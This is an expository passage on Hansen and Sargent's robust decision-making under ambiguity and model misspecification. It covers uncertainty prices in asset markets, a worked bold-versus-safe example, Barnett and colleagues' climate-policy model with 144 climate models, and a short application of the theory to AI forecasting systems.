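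In continuous time, the opponent can change the baseline model so briefly that the change adds arbitrarily little divergence. The smallest rectangular set then contains every alternative except those that, within a finite time, assign positive probability to an event that the baseline rules out. Taking the worst case over so large a set makes a decision maker far too cautious. Good's proposal to inspect the worst-case prior also fails, because the worst case usually lies outside the set of models that she took seriously. For the same reason, the robust rule may be inadmissible, since it may no longer be the best response to any prior over the original models.

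### Hansen and Sargent's resolution

Hansen and Sargent's solution is to represent ambiguity with a set of models and misspecification with a penalty. The parameters of their structured models may drift within a fixed region, and the decision maker has no probabilities for how they move. The region limits the parameters at each moment separately, so the set is already rectangular and doesn't need to be enlarged. Unstructured models stay outside the set, and the opponent incurs a penalty for using them that depends on their distance from the nearest structured model.

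Let S be the shift in the shocks under a structured model, U the shift that the opponent finally chooses, and ς the effect of the shocks on the value of the future. At each moment he minimises

U·ς + (ξ₂/2) |U − S|²,

choosing S from the permitted set and U freely. The solution is U = S − ς/ξ₂, where S reflects ambiguity and −ς/ξ₂ reflects fear of misspecification.

These preferences are dynamically consistent because they are a case of the dynamic variational preferences that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini axiomatised in 2006. When the minimax theorem applies, the decision maker can inspect the worst-case structured model, as Good recommended. She can also assess admissibility across the structured models, provided she allows for misspecification when valuing each one. Her expected utility is guaranteed not to fall below its worst-case value under any model whose discounted entropy,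 measured from the structured set, is no greater than that of the worst-case model.

The solution restricts which structured models the decision maker can use. A cap on total relative entropy does not produce a rectangular set, so Hansen and Sargent limit how fast entropy can build up in each state of the economy. This limit excludes many models that would satisfy the cap, and someone has to specify it. The decision maker also gives up learning about the parameters, because she cannot infer from past data how they will drift. She could learn about fixed parameters, but a restricted set of priors over them is generally not rectangular. Hansen and Sargent suspect that the conflict between admissibility and dynamic consistency also affects their earlier method with two penalties and Hansen and Miao's approach.

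### An investor unsure how long growth will last

In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, Hansen and Sargent apply this method to financial markets. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the paper in 2021, and the estimates given here are from the draft of October 2019. The baseline describes consumption C and a slow-moving growth component Z, with time measured in quarters:

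d log C = 0.01 [ (0.484 + Z) dt + 0.477 dW₁ ]

dZ = −0.014 Z dt + 0.011 dW₁ + 0.025 dW₂.

Consumption grows by about 0.48% a quarter on average. The shock W₁ changes both consumption and its future growth, while W₂ changes only future growth. Z moves 1.4% of the way back to zero each quarter, so about half of any disturbance remains after twelve years.

Hansen and Sargent estimated the model from quarterly US data for 1948 to 2018 on consumption, business income and dividend income per person. Even seventy years of data left the persistence of Z very uncertain. The 10th and 90th percentiles of their estimates for the rate at which Z returns to its mean are 0.5% and 3.7% a quarter, which imply half-lives of about 35 years and under 5 years.

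A single investor with logarithmic utility represents the whole market. She is unsure how strongly growth responds to Z and how quickly Z fades, and both parameters may drift within a region around the baseline. The wider of two regions allows models up to 0.005 nats per quarter (0.02 nats per year) from the baseline, the same distance as the forecaster's undetected growth shortfall. The narrower region allows one-fourth of that distance. Hansen and Sargent set ξ₂ so that the worst-case unstructured model is either 0.005 or 0.02 nats per quarter from the worst-case structured model.

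An *uncertainty price* is the extra expected return the investor requires for each unit of exposure to a shock. It equals the amount by which her worst case lowers the shock's average. At a price of 0.33, an asset that loses 1% when the shock is one standard deviation below average must offer an extra 0.33% a quarter. The table gives the prices for distant payoffs, with the part due to misspecification in brackets. It also shows how much extra data would roughly halve the chance of confusing the worst case with the baseline.

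| Structured region | Misspecification (nats a quarter) | Extra data to halve the error rate | Price of W₁ | Price of W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.005 | 50 years | 0.17 (0.05) | 0.26 (0.09) |
| Wide | 0.02 | 15 years | 0.33 (0.10) | 0.51 (0.17) |
| Narrow | 0.005 | 72 years | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.08) |
| Narrow | 0.02 | 21 years | 0.20 (0.11) | 0.30 (0.17) |

If the investor had no doubts about the model, they would require only 0.005 for exposure to W₁ and nothing for W₂, so almost all of the compensation is for uncertainty about the model. The largest prices depend on the least plausible worst case, although even that case would be hard to rule out with a few decades of data.

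The main result is that uncertainty prices vary with growth. The investor's worst case is that low growth will last longer than the baseline predicts and high growth will fade sooner. Both fears reduce expected growth, so for payoffs in the near future the price of ambiguity is high in booms and slumps and zero when growth is at its average. For distant payoffs, uncertainty prices are higher in slumps than in booms, because in the worst case a boom soon ends, and the fear of losing it ends too. Fear of misspecification adds to this pattern because it is strongest when growth is low.

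This variation depends on which doubts Hansen and Sargent give the investor. When they restrict the structured models so that the worst case lowers average growth without changing its persistence, the prices are constant. The variation also arises when the investor learns. In *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) studied an investor who uses Bayes' rule to update her weights on several models of consumption growth and then slants them pessimistically. Her slanted weights favour a model with persistent growth, and uncertainty again adds more to prices in bad times.

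The paper on tenuous beliefs does not test its prices against financial markets. Hansen and Sargent estimated the growth model without asset prices or returns, because using them could mean assuming that investors knew more than they would have learned from the macroeconomic data alone. The calculation shows that doubts that are hard to settle with data can produce large and varying prices. It does not show whether actual returns follow this pattern, or whether doubt explains those returns better than changes in risk aversion or in the volatility of growth, which other models use to make prices vary.

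In this model, doubt affects only prices, not investment, because with one kind of capital and logarithmic utility, the investor consumes the same share of her capital however much she distrusts her models. Doubt would also change investment if there were several kinds of capital that differed in their exposure to the shocks.

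## What does it advise someone who has many imperfect models?

Under Hansen's theory, a person with many imperfect models lists them, gives each a baseline weight and sets the two penalties. She then finds the action with the highest value after the imagined opponent has changed the probabilities. Finally, she inspects the worst-case probabilities and considers each doubt separately to see which one matters most. This procedure takes more steps than picking the best model or trusting an average of them all.

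### A bold action and a safe one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe action always yields a utility of 5. Under model 1, which has a baseline weight of 0.6, a bold action yields 12 or 8 with equal chance. Under model 2, which has a baseline weight of 0.4, it yields 4 or −2 with equal chance. The bold action averages 10 under model 1 and 1 under model 2, so with full trust it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the decision maker chooses it over the safe action.

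Now suppose she sets ξ₁ at 10 for doubt about the weights and ξ₂ at 5 for doubt about the likelihoods. Doubt about the likelihoods lowers the value of the bold action from 10 to 9.61 under model 1 and from 1 to 0.15 under model 2, where the two outcomes are further apart. Doubt about the weights then shifts weight from model 1 to model 2.

| Doubts switched on | Value of the bold action | Worst-case weight on model 2 | Choice |
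|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.40 | 0.40 | Bold |
| Weights only | 5.40 | 0.62 | Bold |
| Likelihoods only | 5.83 | 0.40 | Bold |
| Both | 4.72 | 0.63 | Safe |

Her choice changes only when she doubts her weights and her likelihoods at the same time. If she had tested each separately, she would have concluded both times that the bold action was robust.

She should inspect the worst case for the bold action she rejected, in which the chance of ending up with −2 rises from 20% to 49%. The worst case for the safe action is uninformative, because she gets 5 whatever happens. If she thinks the bold action's worst case is too pessimistic, she can raise the penalties. She returns to the bold action if she keeps ξ₂ at 5 and raises ξ₁ above about 13.4, or keeps ξ₁ at 10 and raises ξ₂ above about 8.7. Neither change is large, so her case for playing safe is weak.

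Many real decisions are matters of degree. Suppose she can take any fraction of the bold action, and her utility in each outcome moves that same fraction of the way from 5 to the bold payoff. She then takes the full action if she doubts nothing or doubts only the likelihoods, about 70% of it if she doubts only the weights, and about 42% if she doubts both.

In an August lecture, *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, Hansen (2026) also recommends calculating how much each doubt contributes to the total loss in value. Doubt about the weights alone lowers the bold action's value by 1.00 and doubt about the likelihoods alone lowers it by 0.57, but together they lower it by 1.68, which is more than the sum. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages the effect of each doubt over every order in which she could add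 them. Doubt about the weights lowers the action's value by 1.00 if she adds it first and by 1.10 if she adds it second, so its share of the loss is 1.05. The share of doubt about the likelihoods is 0.63.

### Climate policy with 144 climate models

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to a much larger problem. Hansen and three co-authors wrote this April 2026 working paper, which the *Review of Financial Studies* has conditionally accepted. In it, an imaginary planner for the whole economy continually decides how much carbon to emit, how much to invest in ordinary capital and how much to spend on research and development (R&D) for clean energy.

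The planner is uncertain about four things, which Barnett and colleagues call channels:

- **Climate response.** The planner has 144 models of how much warming each tonne of carbon causes, and gives them equal weights.
- **Damages.** There are twenty possible curves for the economic harm from severe warming, again with equal weights. The planner learns which curve is right at some point between 1.5 and 2.5 °C of warming.
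- **Technology.** R&D adds to a stock of knowledge, and the chance of a discovery that ends the need for fossil fuels is proportional to that stock. At the start it is about 1.2% a year.
- **Productivity.** Random shocks change how much capital the economy has.

The penalty ξ₁ applies to the weights on the climate models, and ξ₂ applies to the other three channels. Barnett and colleagues solve the problem with no doubt, with moderate doubt (ξ₂ = 0.1) and with strong doubt (ξ₂ = 0.05). They then repeat the calculation with doubt about one channel at a time. The table shows the planner's initial choices, with emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon a year.

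| Channel in doubt | R&D, % of output (moderate doubt) | R&D, % of output (strong doubt) | Emissions (moderate doubt) | Emissions (strong doubt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.63 | 9.32 | 9.32 |
| Climate response | 0.63 | 0.64 | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Damages | 0.67 | 0.71 | 9.29 | 9.27 |
| Productivity | 0.61 | 0.58 | 9.32 | 9.33 |
| Technology | 1.23 | 2.23 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| All four | 1.44 | 3.34 | 9.01 | 8.48 |

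Of the four channels, technology matters by far the most. Doubt changes R&D much more than emissions, which fall by only 9% even when the planner strongly doubts all four. As in the bold-or-safe example, the doubts reinforce one another. Under strong doubt, their separate effects on R&D add up to only about three-fifths of the total increase.

The worst-case probabilities help explain this ranking. Strong doubt raises the average warming per trillion tonnes of carbon only from 1.86 to 1.95 °C, but it raises the average curvature of damages from 0.17 to 0.27. The steepest curve on the list has a curvature of 0.33. Under strong doubt, the discovery has a 22% chance of coming before the planner learns the damage curve, down from 60%. Barnett and colleagues call the shift in damages under strong doubt "quite extreme", and a reader who agrees should give more weight to the results for moderate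 doubt. The small role of the climate models also depends partly on ξ₁. Barnett and colleagues set it so that reweighting the models initially raises expected warming by as much as misspecification of the temperature equation would have. A lower ξ₁ would give the climate models a larger role.

Apart from the weights on the climate models, doubt about every channel at once has the same effect on some of the results as high risk aversion. Moderate doubt corresponds to a coefficient of risk aversion of 11 on the usual measure, and strong doubt to 21. But Barnett and colleagues point out in slides from May 2026 that a single coefficient cannot reproduce the tests of one channel at a time, because it applies to every channel at once.

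### Why caution can mean acting sooner

Barnett and colleagues find that a planner who becomes more pessimistic about a discovery should spend more on looking for it. To explain this, they study a simpler model with one known damage curve, where the planner doubts only when the discovery will come. In the planner's worst case, the median wait rises from 33 years to 43 under moderate doubt and 66 under strong doubt. The longer wait makes R&D less attractive, but until the discovery comes, the economy remains exposed to climate damage and to uncertainty about when that exposure will end. Doubt therefore lowers the value of the world before the discovery by more than its value afterward, which increases the gain from a discovery.

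With moderate or strong doubt, the larger gain outweighs the longer wait, so R&D rises from 0.75% of output with no doubts to 1.5% with moderate doubt and 2.8% with strong doubt. If the planner becomes much more doubtful still, R&D falls, from 2.9% of output when ξ₂ is 0.01 to 1.6% when ξ₂ is 0.007, because a discovery now seems too remote. That is still about twice what a planner with no doubts spends.

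Similarly, the pension fund in the earlier sections bought its contract because the contract paid out in the outcome the fund feared. A cautious decision maker acts more when acting reduces their exposure to what they doubt, and less when acting adds to that exposure, as the bold action does.

Doubt also affects whether the planner waits for information. In the full model, a planner without doubts typically spends 1.6% of output on R&D just before learning the damage curve and 2.2% just after. Under strong doubt, typical spending is 5.9% before the news and 5.4% after it, so the planner no longer waits to spend. Spending after the news ranges from about 0.4% to 9.5% of output between the 10th and 90th percentiles, depending on what the planner has learned. The planner does wait to some extent on emissions, cutting them by a further 10% to 12% after the news.

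The planner spends early on knowledge because it is valuable if the news is bad. Barnett and colleagues divide the value of an extra unit of knowledge into its sources. When the planner has strong doubts, a little over half of the value comes from being better prepared when the damage curve becomes known. When the planner has no doubts, that share is just over a quarter.

Barnett and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrations, because the model is too stylised for a formal calibration. In the model, a single discovery ends all emissions, which makes R&D unusually good at removing exposure. They found the same pattern when the discovery came in two steps, but the planner spent substantially less on R&D when they assumed that doing without fossil fuels would reduce output by less. The model also has no wasteful governments or competing countries. The results therefore support the direction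 of the effect better than any particular R&D budget.

### What this implies for AI-driven models

Hansen and Sargent reject the idea that abundant data can replace a model. Data "don't 'speak for themselves'", they write, and what people call learning is inferring the parameters of a family of models that somebody has assumed. A large machine-learning system therefore still faces the problem of imperfect models, even though it learns from so much data and nobody writes down its theory. Data may also be plentiful overall but scarce on the question that matters. For example, past temperature records, however many, don't directly show what four degrees of warming would do to an economy.

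Sargent has applied this argument to AI. In September 2026, he said that every AI algorithm contains a parametric model and hidden assumptions, and may fail when conditions change. In December, EconoTimes' *Nobel Economist Sargent Says AI Cannot Replace Human Judgment* (2026) reported his view that AI can help with precisely defined research tasks but cannot replace economists' judgment about an open-ended economy. The theory supports his point about assumptions, which applies to any method of learning from data, but not his claim about judgment, because human economists also infer the parameters of models they have assumed.

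In his August lecture, Hansen linked the theory to a branch of machine learning called PAC-Bayesian analysis, which studies how well a weighted collection of predictors will perform on new data. Both methods start from baseline weights and use relative entropy to penalize departures from them. The PAC-Bayesian method moves weight towards predictors that fitted past data well, whereas the opponent in Hansen's theory moves it towards models under which the decision would turn out badly. Standard PAC-Bayesian guarantees also assume that new data will come from the same source as the old, which someone who fears misspecification doubts.

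Applying the procedure to AI models is an inference from the theory. Suppose a company asks five AI forecasting systems for the chance that demand will collapse, and all five answer 10%. Each system can serve as a baseline model if it supplies probabilities and not just a single forecast. Because the systems agree, reweighting them leaves the chance at 10%, and only ξ₂ can protect the company from an error all five share. If a collapse would lower utility by 10 units and ξ₂ is 10, the worst-case chance of collapse is 23%.

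Agreement among the five is weak evidence if developers trained them on much the same data. Suppose the errors of n models are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. The same caution applies to the 144 climate models, which Barnett and colleagues built from the results of two earlier sets of experiments. Someone who counts models as if they were independent will set ξ₂ too high.

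The company can use past accuracy to adjust the weights on the five systems, but past accuracy can't rule out new errors. A long run of good forecasts is therefore a better reason to raise ξ₁ than ξ₂.

### Omitted events and the cost of computing

The worst case excludes any event that the baseline rules out, however small the penalties are. The climate planner's worst case therefore can't include learning the damage curve before 1.5 °C of warming, or a curve steeper than the twentieth. Barnett and colleagues also leave out pandemics, nuclear war and political chaos. They reject the view that "you have to do everything to do something", though they see value in research that compares several kinds of catastrophe.

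Adding the missing event to the list can change the answer more than any reasonable change in the penalties. In the bold-or-safe example, no outcome is worse than −2, so the bold action cannot be worth less than −2 however doubtful the decision maker is. Suppose she adds a third model, with a weight of 1%, under which the bold action yields −50. With full trust, the bold action is still worth 5.84, and she takes it. With ξ₁ at 10 and full trust in the likelihoods, adding the model lowers the action's value from 5.40 to −7.2, because the opponent raises the new model's weight from 1% to 72%, which she may well find unreasonable. A penalty that is moderate for one list of models can be extreme for another, so she should inspect the worst case again whenever she changes the list.

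Large problems also take a lot of computation to solve. Barnett and colleagues first compute the economy's value after both the discovery and the news about damages. From that, they compute its value under each of the twenty damage curves with the discovery still to come. They separately calculate the case in which the discovery comes first, and then solve for the planner's initial choices. Each stage before the discovery requires solving a differential equation in three variables (capital, knowledge and temperature). To avoid a fourth variable, they left out the delay of about ten years before emissions have their full effect on temperature. They also left out learning about which climate model is right. Estimating the model formally would mean repeating all these calculations for each set of parameters.

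Switching on each doubt alone means solving the decision problem more times. With four sources of doubt, the decision maker has to solve it six times, once with no doubts, once for each source and once with all of them. Shapley values require a solution for every combination of doubts, or 16 with four sources and 1,024 with ten, and she has to repeat them for every setting of the penalties. With ten doubtful inputs, she may have to group them before she starts, and the grouping can hide which input matters.
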